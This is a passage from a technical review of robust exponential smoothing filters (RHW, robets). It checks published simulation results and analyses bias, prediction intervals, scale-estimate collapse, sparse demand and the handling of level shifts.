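### Heavy-tailed noise

Gelper and colleagues describe their fourth type of noise as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3. The MSFEs they report, 3,475 for the classical method and 2,639 for RHW, cannot be right for that distribution.

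The five methods in their study treat past outliers very differently, yet all have an MSFE above 2,600, so most of the error must come from the noise in the observation being forecast. With 1,000 forecasts, an MSFE of 2,639 requires either one noise value of about 1,600 or several in the hundreds. This t distribution has about a one in two million chance of producing a value that large in 1,000 draws, and several values in the hundreds would be even less likely.

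The paper has two other inconsistencies. The tau-squared scale of the RHW errors is 7.23, but a measure that discounts large errors should be below the true MSFE, which is about 4 under the stated noise. The reported standard error of about 0.5 would fit an MSFE near 4 but not one near 3,000. Either the simulated noise had much heavier tails than the paper says, or the program had an error. The average smoothing parameters for this setting come from the same series and are equally doubtful.

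Cipra and Hanzák state that the noise variance is 3, and their MSFEs of 4.33 for the classical method and 3.79 with clipping are plausible. The formula gives 4.4 for the classical method. Clipping lowered the MSFE by 0.54, or 12%. No method can remove the noise variance of 3 in the observation being forecast. Subtracting it leaves about 1.3 for the classical method and 0.8 with clipping, a reduction of roughly 40%. For the series with a wandering level and no trend, clipping lowered the MSFE by only 2%, because the small $\alpha$ of 0.095 had already averaged out most of the noise.

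### The bias that clipping leaves

One-sided outliers pull ordinary forecasts upwards, and clipping reduces this pull but does not remove it. In Gelper and colleagues' study, the median forecast error was significantly below zero for every method, including RHW.

The size of the bias follows from a balance. Over a long series, the errors that enter the updates must average zero, since the level would otherwise keep drifting. Suppose that 5% of observations are 20 too high, that the noise has standard deviation 1, and that the forecasts are too high by $b$. For the classical method, the pulls balance when

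$$0.95\,b = 0.05\,(20 - b)$$

which gives $b = 1$. In the clipped version, each outlier pulls with the limit of 2.28 scale units instead of $20-b$. The filter also clips about 2.2% of the good observations, which slightly weakens their downward pull:

$$0.95 \times 0.978\; b = 0.05 \times 2.28$$

The solution is $b = 0.12$. The outliers also raise the scale estimate by about 8%, which increases the bias to 0.13. If 10% of observations are outliers, the bias is at least twice as large.

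A bias of this size adds its square, about 0.02, to the MSFE, so it explains little of the remaining gap between clean and contaminated series. It matters more for forecasts summed over many periods, such as those for annual purchasing, because the bias accumulates while random errors partly cancel.

Whether the classical bias is a fault depends on what the forecast is for. If the outliers are promotions that will continue at the same rate, average sales are 1 unit above the ordinary level, so the classical forecast is right on average and the clipped forecast is almost 0.9 too low. A planner who uses RHW for such a product needs to add the expected effect of promotions separately.

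### Series that do not fit the model

Holt's method is optimal for the series in the first simulation, but real series rarely suit a method so well. Gelper and colleagues therefore also simulated series from two other models. One is an ARIMA(1,1,1) process, whose level changes substantially at every step, and the other is a fixed straight line with correlated noise. They added symmetric outliers to 5% of the observations.

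| Method | ARIMA, clean | ARIMA, outliers | Straight line, clean | Straight line, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Holt | 1.58 | 20.03 | 1.55 | 9.95 |
| 2-sigma rule, then classical Holt | 4.25 | 7.25 | 1.61 | 3.44 |
| RHW with an unbounded scale | 1.44 | 19.71 | 1.61 | 3.81 |
| RHW | 1.67 | 5.98 | 1.61 | 3.36 |

The 2-sigma rule did badly on clean ARIMA series because it assumes the data follow a straight line over 20 observations, so it treated ordinary movements of the level as outliers.

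RHW was again the best method with outliers, but on the ARIMA series its MSFE rose to 3.6 times the clean value. The part of each outlier that remains after clipping is too small to explain this. At $\alpha = 0.6$, an extreme outlier moves the level by less than 2 units, so having 5% of such outliers should raise MSFE by about 0.2, but it rose by 4.3. This may be because the filter sometimes clips real movements of a fast-changing level and falls behind, but the paper does not examine the cause.

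Crevits and Croux tested *robets* on all fifteen of its model forms, using 500 series of 40 observations for each. Both *robets* and *ets*, its non-robust counterpart, selected the model form automatically. On clean series, *robets* had a larger root mean squared error than *ets* for fourteen of the fifteen forms, by about 4% on average. With 5% outliers, the error of *ets* was 1.8 to 3.4 times that of *robets* across the fifteen forms.

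The most striking result on real data comes from the telephone series. Gelper and colleagues forecast the five months after month 84, right after the promotion. The MSFE was 2,423 for the classical method, 174 for the 2-sigma rule and 37 for RHW, which correspond to typical errors of 49, 13 and 6. But these are five forecasts from one origin in one series, and that origin is close to the worst possible for the classical method, so the example shows how much pre-filtering can help but not how often it does.

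### Results on large collections of real series

The results of Crevits and Croux on the M3 competition data do not support the first simulation's suggestion that pre-filtering is worthwhile even when outliers are rare. In that simulation, RHW lost 0.10 on clean series and gained 4.90 on series with symmetric outliers, so it would improve average accuracy if more than 2% of series had such outliers. The table shows the symmetric percentage error on the M3 data for forecasts up to 18 periods ahead.

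| Periods ahead | Mean, *ets* | Mean, *robets* | Median, *ets* | Median, *robets* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 17.0 | 21.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

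The robust method, *robets*, had the larger mean error at nine of the ten horizons, but the median errors were nearly equal. The two methods performed about the same on most series, and the difference in means came from a minority on which *robets* did much worse. For example, errors 30 points larger on 100 series would be enough to produce the one-step-ahead gap of 1.0. Crevits and Croux do not identify these series, but they do show a quarterly series on which *robets* did much better, where the last observation before the forecasts was an outlier.

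This problem could not appear in the simulations, because their series contained outliers but no lasting changes of level. Real economic series contain both. Gelper and colleagues expected some loss of forecast accuracy after a level shift, because the filter treats the first few observations after it as outliers.

Barrow and colleagues also describe the method of Crevits and Croux as performing poorly on real data. They changed only the fitting criterion, not the updates. They tested this change on the M3 series, weekly sales of 229 consumer goods and 89 series of Australian tourist numbers, forecasting from several origins in each series. The table gives the average absolute error relative to standard fitting, so values below 1 are improvements.

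| Fitting criterion | M3 yearly | M3 quarterly | M3 monthly | M3 other | Consumer goods | Tourism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Huber | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Absolute error | 1.003 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.971 |
| Huber | 1.578 | 0.997 | 1.034 | 1.214 | 0.984 | 2.200 |

The gains from the pseudo-Huber loss are small, but it did not do worse on any of the six groups. The measure differs from the one Crevits and Croux used, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. Robust fitting is a safer change than pre-filtering because each observation still enters the level update unaltered, so the forecasts can follow a real shift.

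Like *robets*, the Huber criterion ranked among the best methods on the typical series but had a few enormous errors that ruined its average. The printed formula may explain this. Barrow and colleagues define the loss as the squared error up to a threshold $q$ and the absolute error beyond it. Huber's actual function continues smoothly at the threshold. With $q = 100$, the printed loss falls from 10,000 to 100 as the error passes the threshold, so a parameter search can improve the criterion by making errors larger. If the program used this formula, the results are weak evidence about the Huber loss itself.

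*Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs*, a more recent paper, reports a much larger gain. It extends simple smoothing with an optimisation that selects which observations to treat as outliers and corrects them. On the series of network traffic to a cloud server, the reported mean squared error at $\alpha = 0.5$ was 0.32, compared with 16.89 for simple smoothing.

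The reported 98% reduction is too large to be an ordinary forecasting gain. With simple smoothing at $\alpha = 0.5$, an isolated outlier of size $D$ adds $D^2$ to the squared error when it occurs and a further $D^2/3$ afterwards. Perfect cleaning can remove only the second part, a quarter of the total, because no method can forecast the outlier. The comparison therefore probably does not count the errors at the outliers in the same way for both methods. The optimisation also uses the whole series at once, including the values after each suspected outlier, which a forecaster working in real time does not have.

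### How can a user tell which series need the filter?

Crevits and Croux advise using the robust method when a series contains outliers and the standard method otherwise. They did not test this rule on the M3 data, and applying it requires a way to recognise outliers.

*robets* can mark the observations it clipped, so one rule is to use the robust method only on series with at least one mark. The settings determine how often this rule picks out clean series by mistake. A clean series of 69 observations, the median length in the M3 data, has about a 4% chance of at least one false mark with the settings of Crevits and Croux. With those of Gelper and colleagues, the chance is about 78%, so the rule would send most clean series to the robust method. Both figures assume normal errors and a correct scale.

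A real change of level also produces marks, but these usually come in a run with the same sign, whereas typing errors and strikes tend to leave single marks. A user can check for this pattern in past data, but not at the most recent observation, where the choice of method matters most.

Another approach is to run both methods over the last few years and keep the one with the smaller forecast errors. However, outliers are rare, and at $\alpha = 0.36$ the excess from each one falls to about a tenth of its first value after five steps. With two outliers in five years of monthly data, only about ten of the 60 forecasts show whether filtering helps. The comparison is more reliable across a group of similar products because it includes more outliers.

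Knowledge from outside the series is better than either test. A company that records its promotions, strikes and stock shortages can see which products have outliers and can often correct the affected values directly. The filter is then most useful for events that nobody recorded.

### Prediction intervals

Companies use prediction intervals to set safety stocks. Gelper and colleagues gave no formula for them and left the question to future research. For *robets*, Crevits and Croux use the usual formula for normal errors. With additive errors, the 95% interval one step ahead is

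$$\hat y_{t+1|t} \pm 1.96\,\sigma$$

and with multiplicative errors it is $\hat y_{t+1|t}(1 \pm 1.96\,\sigma)$. If $\sigma$ is a robust scale, it measures the size of ordinary errors and discounts the rare large ones. This is what a filter needs, but a prediction interval has to allow for the large errors too.

For Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom, the biweight scale at $k = 2$ settles at about 1.2, while the standard deviation is 1.73. If we ignore the uncertainty in the level, the intervals cover the following shares of future observations.

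| Intended coverage | Interval from the biweight scale | Interval from the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 95% | 98% |

The robust interval is nearly right at 80% but much too narrow at 99%. A shop that stocks the forecast plus 2.33 scale units expects to run out in 1% of periods, but with this noise and a scale of 1.2, it would run out in 3.4%.

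With 5% outliers of size 20 and otherwise normal noise, the classical forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 5 at $\alpha = 0.36$, so the 95% interval is roughly ±10. It contains nearly every ordinary observation and no outliers, so its coverage is close to 95%. The robust interval is about ±2.3 and covers 92% of observations. The narrower interval is more useful for ordinary months, as long as the user knows that it doesn't allow for the next strike or promotion.

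Random variation in the scale estimate also reduces coverage. At the settings of Gelper and colleagues, the running scale has a typical error of 20%, and a 95% interval built from it covers about 93% of future values even when the noise is normal. With the steadier scale of Crevits and Croux, the interval covers about 94%.

Classical Holt-Winters intervals are also usually too narrow. Goodwin attributes this partly to uncertainty about the model, the smoothing parameters and the starting values, which the standard formula ignores. He describes a Bayesian method by Bermúdez and two co-authors that accounts for uncertainty about the parameters and starting values. On the M3 data, its 90% intervals contained 91% of the monthly observations and 88% of the quarterly ones. The studies of RHW and *robets* measure only the accuracy of point forecasts.

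A simple alternative to the normal formula is to take the interval limits from the distribution of the filter's past forecast errors, before clipping. For a forecast five months ahead, the errors should come from earlier forecasts made five months ahead. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tails, but it needs a long series, because with 100 past errors each limit of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme errors on that side.

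## Why can the filter start slowly or lock up?

Pre-filtering works only if the scale estimate is roughly right. If the estimate is far too small, the filter clips nearly every ordinary observation as an outlier, so the forecasts hardly respond to the data. This can happen at the start of a series, when the starting scale is too small, or later, after a stretch of almost perfect forecasts. The estimate usually recovers, but slowly, because it can grow only by a limited percentage with each observation.

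A burn-in, a stretch at the start of a series when the forecasts are not yet usable, can result from errors in the starting level and trend, errors in the starting seasonal values, or a starting scale that is too small. The first two also affect the classical method, which has no scale estimate.

### Starting values that fade slowly

In simple smoothing at $\alpha = 0.05$, an error in the starting level takes about 14 observations to halve and 59 to fall to 5% of its original size.

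A trend makes the fading much slower. The slowest part of a starting error then shrinks at each step by a factor equal to the larger root of

$$x^2 - (2-\alpha-\alpha\beta)\,x + (1-\alpha) = 0$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$ this root is 0.986, so that part takes 51 observations to halve. If the starting level is right but the starting trend is 0.1 per period too high, the level is about 1.5 too high after 42 observations and still 0.9 too high after 100.

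Seasonal values take longer still because the method corrects each only once per cycle. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, a starting error takes about 4.5 cycles to halve. That is 54 observations for monthly data and more than 700 for hourly data with a weekly cycle.

These calculations assume no clipping. A scale that is too small slows the correction further, because the level can move by at most $\alpha k\hat\sigma_t$ per observation, however large the starting error is.

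### How fast the scale estimate can grow

The limit on growth follows from the scale recursion. The biweight loss never exceeds its constant $c$, so one observation can multiply the squared scale by at most $1 + \lambda_\sigma(c-1)$. The scale itself therefore grows by at most the factor

$$g = \sqrt{1+\lambda_\sigma(c-1)}$$

The scale grows by a factor of exactly $g$ at each observation whose error is more than $k$ times the old scale, whether the error is 3 or 3,000 times that scale. The scale therefore needs at least $\ln F/\ln g$ observations to grow by a factor $F$.

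The scale also has a fastest rate of decline. A perfectly predicted observation has a loss of zero and multiplies the scale by $\sqrt{1-\lambda_\sigma}$.

| Settings | Largest rise per observation | Largest fall per observation | Observations needed to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ (Gelper and colleagues) | 14.2% | 10.6% | at least 18 |
| $k = 3$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.1$ (Crevits and Croux) | 14.5% | 5.1% | at least 17 |
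| $k = 2$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$ (Lee and Shin) | 0.76% | 0.50% | at least 306 |

Recovery takes longer than these minimums because more errors fall inside the limit as the scale approaches its correct value, which slows its growth. With normal errors and a starting scale ten times too small, the average path at $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ takes about 17 observations to reach half the correct scale and 35 to reach 90% of it. At $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$, it takes about 310 and 690 observations, respectively.

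The level can hardly move until the scale has grown to match the errors. Suppose the typical forecast error is 0.5 but the scale starts at 0.05, with $\alpha = 0.05$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$. Clipped errors can then move the level by at most 0.75 in the first 100 observations and 5.7 in the first 300, apart from movement due to the trend. The filter cannot follow a larger shift in that time.

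The published recipe estimates the starting scale from the data, which makes a tenfold underestimate very unlikely for ordinary noisy series. If the start-up deviations are ten independent normal values, the chance is below one in 10,000. The chance of an underestimate by half is roughly 5%, but at $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ the scale can recover from that in as few as six observations.

Lee and Shin, by contrast, start every scale at 0.1 by default, whatever the data, and update it with the same recursion, using $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$. If typical errors were 0.5, the scale would need at least 214 time steps to catch up, and their streams have only 904 to 2,016 steps. Yet their method recovered missing values more accurately than its competitors on all four real data sets, even with artificial outliers in up to 20% of the entries.

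A likely reason is that Lee and Shin started from good values for everything else. They fitted the pattern to the first three seasons with a procedure that removes outliers, so the filter had less to correct. However, they compared whole methods, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the starting scale.

### Lock-up after constant data

Even after a good start, the filter's scale estimate can shrink towards zero. This can happen when the forecasts match a long run of values exactly, for example because a sensor is stuck, a price stays fixed for months, or someone filled a gap with the last known value. Each exact match shrinks the estimate further. The table shows the effect of 50 in a row.

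| Settings | Scale after 50 perfect forecasts | Observations needed to return |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.4% of its former size | at least 43 |
| $k = 3$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.1$ | 7% | at least 20 |
| $k = 2$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$ | 78% | at least 34 |

A small $\lambda_\sigma$ protects against the collapse but slows any recovery. At $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$, the scale takes 34 observations just to regain the 22% it lost.

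Suppose a sensor normally reads about 50 with noise of standard deviation 1, and the filter uses $\alpha = 0.3$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$. The sensor sticks at 50 for 50 readings, and by the time it works again the true level is 55. The filter's scale estimate has fallen to 0.004, so the first new reading can move the level by only about 0.003. This limit grows by 14% per reading, and the filter takes 38 readings to close half of the gap, compared with two for ordinary smoothing.

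The collapse is slower when $\alpha$ is small and the series settles at a constant value that the forecasts have not yet reached. The errors then shrink by a fraction $\alpha$ per step, and the scale cannot fall much faster than the errors do. At $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$, this slows the collapse when $\alpha$ is below about 0.11. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the scale eventually falls by 5% per step instead of 10.6%.

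A scale that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, because each update multiplies the old scale by a finite number. The filter then clips every error to zero, and the forecasts follow the starting line forever. The published procedure produces a zero scale whenever six of the ten start-up observations lie exactly on one straight line, for instance when six of them are zero. The repeated-median line then passes through those six points, so the median deviation from it is zero. A program may also return undefined values when the scale is zero, because a perfect forecast makes it divide zero by zero.

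A programming mistake with missing observations can cause the same collapse. Ordinary smoothing can handle a gap by setting the forecast error to zero, but if RHW code also passes that zero to the scale recursion, it treats the gap as a perfect forecast. Ten missing values at $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ would cut the scale to about a third of its value. The program should leave the scale unchanged when an observation is missing.

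### Sparse demand

Many spare parts and slow-moving products sell nothing in most periods. If at least six of the ten start-up observations are zero, the starting level, trend and scale are all zero, and RHW forecasts zero sales in every later period.

A positive starting scale does not solve the problem. Suppose a product sells 10 units in every tenth period and nothing in between, so average demand is 1 unit per period. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and the settings of Gelper and colleagues, each sale raises the scale by 14%, but the nine periods without sales that follow reduce it by more than half. The scale therefore falls by 47% from one sale to the next, and the level falls too. With the settings of Crevits and Croux, the scale falls by 20% from one sale to the next. Under both settings the forecast tends to zero, while the forecast from ordinary smoothing fluctuates around the right average.

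Whether the scale collapses depends on how often the product sells. With regular sales at $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$, the scale keeps its size if one period in four has a sale, but slowly collapses if only one in five does. The filter suits these products poorly either way, because their rare large values are the demand that the company wants to forecast.

Zeros can also follow a regular pattern. *tsrobprep* (2021), which describes the R package of the same name, includes a German solar power generation series in which half of the observations are zero. It calls the outliers in this series especially hard to detect and recommends human supervision when a program cleans extreme values.

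Nights would be a problem for RHW in such a series. If the data are hourly, with twelve dark hours whose zeros the seasonal pattern predicts exactly, then at $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ the scale falls to 26% of its evening size by dawn and needs at least 11 hours to recover. The filter would therefore clip ordinary variation in sunshine for most of the day. With the settings of Crevits and Croux, the scale falls to 53% and needs at least five hours.

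### Sudden changes in volatility

The size of the noise can also change abruptly, for instance when a market enters a crisis or a company starts selling to a few large customers. The scale recursion suits only gradual changes.

Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast errors jumps from 1 to 3. At $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ and $k = 2$, the filter at first clips about 45% of the observations, although all are genuine. The scale estimate takes at least nine observations to triple. On the average path, it reaches half its new value after about six observations and 90% after about 24. At $\lambda_\sigma = 0.01$, it takes at least 146 observations to triple.

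Clipping can hurt the forecasts less than the amount of clipping suggests. When the noise grows and the level moves no faster than before, the filter should smooth more slowly, and clipping has that effect. In the earlier example of a wandering level with step variance 0.2, the best $\alpha$ falls from 0.36 to 0.14 when the standard deviation of the noise triples.

Prediction intervals are affected more. Immediately after the rise, an intended 95% interval built from the old scale contains only 49% of the new observations. A company that bases its safety stock on this interval would run short when demand becomes erratic.

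After a fall in volatility, the clipping limit is instead too wide for a while. If the standard deviation drops from 3 to 1, the scale estimate takes at least ten observations to catch up at $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$. An outlier right after the drop can move the cleaned observation almost 7 new standard deviations away from the forecast, compared with the usual limit of about 2.3.

Removing the limit on growth would make the filter adapt faster but remove much of its protection against outliers. The limit lets RHW cope with a short run of outliers, although Abrami and colleagues argue that cleaning methods like RHW cannot handle several in a row. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a correct scale of 1 and the settings of Gelper and colleagues, five consecutive outliers of 20 double the clipping limit and move the level by 4.5, compared with 16.6 under ordinary smoothing. The scale recursion cannot distinguish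 five outliers from the first five observations of a noisier period.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection against lock-up is a floor, a value below which the scale may not fall:

$$\hat\sigma_t \leftarrow \max(\hat\sigma_t,\ \sigma_{\min})$$

At $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$, a floor at a quarter of the usual scale lets the scale estimate recover from any collapse in as few as 11 observations, and a floor at half the usual scale reduces this to six. The higher floor does little harm, because even in a very quiet period the filter still clips errors at roughly one usual standard deviation.

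The floor should be based on a quantity that does not collapse along with the scale estimate. The median absolute value of all past errors works because it falls to zero only when at least half of the errors are zero. For rounded data, the floor should also be no smaller than the rounding unit. If the median of the absolute start-up deviations is zero, the starting scale can be 1.25 times their mean absolute value.

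The filter is unsuitable for sparse demand even with a floor. In the example with a sale of 10 units every tenth period, a floor of 1 unit stops the collapse, but the forecast settles at about 0.25 units per period, about a quarter of average demand. Ordinary smoothing, or a method that forecasts the size of a sale and the time between sales separately, is a better choice.

For a series with regular quiet hours, the forecaster can keep separate scales for day and night, so that the zeros affect only the night scale. Lee and Shin similarly keep a separate scale for each series in a collection, because some series may vary more than others.

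To shorten a slow start, a forecaster who wants a small $\lambda_\sigma$ in the long run can begin with a larger one, for example $1/(t+1)$ for observation $t$, until this falls to the chosen value. If that value is 0.01, a starting scale ten times too small needs at least 45 observations to catch up, compared with 306 when $\lambda_\sigma$ is constant. However, early outliers then have more influence on the scale.

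Another option is to estimate the scale from a moving window of recent data, so that old mistakes disappear completely. Gelper, Schettlinger and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Online Scale Estimation in Time Series*, use the height of the triangle formed by three successive observations, which is the distance of the middle one from the line joining its neighbours:

$$h_i = \left|\,y_{i+1} - \frac{y_i + y_{i+2}}{2}\,\right|$$

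The height is 2 for the observations 50, 53 and 52. The estimate is a low quantile of the heights in the window, multiplied by a constant that makes it correct for normal noise.

This estimate does not use the forecasts, so it stays accurate even when the filter's level is far off. But it measures only the noise in the observations, so it needs a correction before it can serve as the scale of the forecast errors. In simple smoothing with the best $\alpha$, the standard deviation of the forecast errors is $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ times that of the noise, or 1.25 times at $\alpha = 0.36$. The method also assumes that any three neighbouring observations lie near a straight line, so a strong seasonal pattern would have to be removed first.

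A window estimate of the scale can also fall to zero, which the 2007 paper calls implosion; it calls a rise to infinity explosion. In a window of 20 observations, the recommended estimate is based on the fifth smallest of the 18 heights. Seven identical values in a row produce five heights of zero, so the estimate becomes zero. The recursion at $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ would still be at 46% of its old size after seven perfect forecasts. After a long stuck run, though, the window estimate is positive again once 14 new observations have arrived, and after 20 the run no longer affects it. The paper advises a higher quantile where exactly aligned values are a greater danger than outliers. Even then, the estimate needs a floor.

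*Online analysis of time series by the Qn estimator* (Nunkesser, Fried and colleagues, 2009) gives a fast way to update another window estimate, Qn, which is based on the smaller differences between pairs of observations. It reports that Qn tracks changing volatility reliably even with many large outliers. *Regression-based, regression-free and model-free approaches for robust online scale estimation* (Schettlinger, Gelper and colleagues, 2010) compares several designs and finds that none is best overall. Model-free estimates did especially well with level shifts and strongly curved trends. Estimates based on triangles or on lines fitted within the window tolerated more outliers and were much more precise.

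A user can also monitor how often the filter clips, and four or more clips among the last 20 observations are a good reason to inspect the series. With normal errors and a correct scale, the filter clips about 2% of observations at the settings of Gelper and colleagues, so the probability of that many clips is below one in 1,000. The scale is probably too small if the clipped errors have mixed signs, and the level has probably changed if nearly all have the same sign.

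## What happens when the level really changes?

The filter treats the first observations after a real change of level as outliers, so it reaches the new level late. After a shift of 20 scale units, it takes nearly twice as long as ordinary smoothing.

### A shift of 20 scale units, step by step

Suppose the level has been constant, the scale estimate is 1, and the series then jumps by 20 and stays there without noise. The settings are the same as in the earlier outlier example, with simple smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$. Ordinary smoothing closes 30% of the remaining gap at every observation. Per observation, the filter moves the level by at most $0.3 \times 2\hat\sigma_t$, and its scale estimate grows by at most 14.2%.

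| Observation after the shift | Scale estimate | Clipping limit | Move of the level | Remaining gap, RHW | Remaining gap, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 0.69 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.61 | 0.78 | 18.5 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.98 | 0.89 | 17.6 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.88 | 1.17 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 2.89 | 5.78 | 1.73 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 7.54 | 2.26 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
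| 12 | 4.56 | 9.11 | 1.39 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 3.56 | 7.12 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The filter clips the first ten observations after the shift, which is ten months in monthly data. From the eleventh on, the scale estimate is large enough that the filter stops clipping and behaves like ordinary smoothing.

The filter recovers because its scale estimate rises. If the scale stayed fixed at 1, the level could move by at most 0.6 per observation. A method that rejects values far from the forecast would never reach the new level, because every new observation would be as far from the forecast as the first.

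| Method | Observations until the gap is below 1 | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 9 | 67 |
| RHW, $k = 3$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.1$ (Crevits and Croux) | 14 | 141 |
| RHW, $k = 2$, $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$ (Gelper and colleagues) | 16 | 176 |
| Clipping at $k = 2$ with a fixed scale | 32 | 346 |
| Rejecting every error beyond 2 | never | grows by 20 per observation |

The forecast error that the filter adds depends strongly on the size of the shift. The filter adds no error for a shift of less than 2.28 scale units, because it doesn't clip it.

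| Size of the shift | Observations until gap below 1, ordinary | Same, RHW | Total absolute error, ordinary | Same, RHW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 22 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 33 | 61 |
| 20 | 9 | 16 | 67 | 176 |
| 100 | 13 | 31 | 333 | 1,770 |

Once a level shift is large, each doubling of its size adds about two observations to the time ordinary smoothing takes to recover and about seven to the time the filter takes. The damage is therefore concentrated in a few series with large shifts. This may explain why *robets* has larger average errors on the M3 data, although nobody has checked.

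When the model includes a trend, a level shift also creates false growth in the forecast, which the filter delays but does not prevent. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trend estimated by classical Holt smoothing peaks at 1.45 per period after five observations, while the RHW estimate peaks at 1.29 after eleven. At the RHW peak, the one-step forecast is almost exactly right, but the forecast for twelve periods ahead is 14 too high.

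### A wide limit afterwards

The scale estimate peaks at 4.6 times its proper size on the twelfth observation. At the next observation, the filter would leave any value within 10.4 units of the forecast unclipped, compared with 2.28 units in a calm period. So the protection against outliers is weakest just after the filter has caught up with a shift.

An outlier of 20 that arrives right after the sixteenth observation moves the level by about 2.4, which is three and a half times as much as usual but less than the 6 under ordinary smoothing. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the scale estimate takes about seven more observations to fall to 2 and about twelve to fall to 1.5.

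### Runs of outliers

A run of outliers looks the same as a level shift until the run ends. The slow recovery in the first table helps here, because the estimated level has moved less by the time the series returns to normal. In the next table, every outlier in a run is 20 too high, and the last two columns give the sum of the absolute forecast errors after the run.

| Length of the run | Level too high by, ordinary | Level too high by, RHW | Later error, ordinary | Later error, RHW |
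|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 34 | 5 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 55 | 15 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 65 | 50 |
| 12 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 66 | 64 |
| 15 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 66 | 80 |

For runs of up to twelve values, the filter does better after the run ends. For longer runs it does worse, because its level has risen to the high values and clipping slows its return. With these settings, the filter in effect treats a run of up to about ten values as a disturbance and a longer one as a change. No one sets this boundary directly, and it moves when $\alpha$, $k$ or $\lambda_\sigma$ changes. A planner who knows that promotions last at most two months would choose a much lower one.

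### Why the first surprising value cannot settle it

A forecasting filter is one-sided, meaning it uses only observations up to the present. Gelper and colleagues suggest rules for detecting structural breaks as one remedy for shifts, and point to Kirkendall's method. *Monitoring for outliers and level shifts in kalman filter implementations* (Kirkendall, 1992) assumes that each observation comes from one of three models: steady, outlier or level shift. It compares four criteria for choosing among them and estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood. The method builds on an idea from Harrison and Stevens (1976).

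A small calculation shows what such a classification can achieve. A Kalman filter keeps both an estimate of the level and the variance of that estimate, which together determine how far an observation moves the level. In this example, the noise has variance 1 and the filter updates steadily at $\alpha = 0.3$, which corresponds to a level variance of 0.43 before each observation. An outlier adds 400 to the variance of the noise, and a shift adds 400 to the variance of the level.

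| Model | Level variance | Noise variance | Variance of the forecast error | Share of the error that enters the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.43 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.30 |
| Outlier | 0.43 | 401 | 401.43 | 0.001 |
| Level shift | 400.43 | 1 | 401.43 | 0.998 |

The outlier and shift models require opposite responses but give the forecast error exactly the same distribution. An error of 20 clearly rules out the steady model but is equally likely under the other two, so their relative probability depends only on how often each event occurs. If 5% of observations are outliers and 0.5% begin a shift, the probability of a shift is about 9%. The adjustment with the smallest expected squared error is then 9% of the error, or 1.8 units. RHW moves the level by 0.7 units, and ordinary smoothing moves it by 6.

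The next observation is much more informative. Suppose outliers occur independently and are always 20 too high. If the next value is back near the old level, a level shift is almost ruled out. If it is high again, the probability that the level has changed rises to about two thirds, and a third high value raises it to 97%. The second value is stronger evidence when outliers vary in size, because two unrelated outliers rarely land in the same place. If their sizes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 20, two high values close together raise the probability to about 97%.

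These figures depend on outliers being independent. If promotions usually last two months, a second high value is weak evidence of a shift.

Some causes of a level change cannot be told apart from the data alone, however long one waits. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves this for sensor readings. If a tank's water level rises by some amount, or the sensor starts to read too high by the same amount, the readings will always have the same distribution. Only outside information can help, such as a limit on how fast the tank can fill. Similarly, a change in how a company counts its sales can look the same as a change in the sales themselves. Someone forecasting the recorded figures doesn't need to know which happened, because the forecasts should move to the new level either way.

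### What waiting one or two observations buys

A simple rule based on this evidence leaves the level alone at a surprising value, waits for one or two more values, and moves the level to their average if all of them are surprising in the same direction. The table compares this rule with the other methods on the noise-free example. For the shift, the total includes the error on the first day, but for outliers it includes only the errors afterwards.

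| Method | Shift of 20 | One outlier of 20 | Two outliers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 67 | 20 | 34 |
| RHW | 176 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait for one confirming value | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait for two confirming values | 60 | 0 | 0 |
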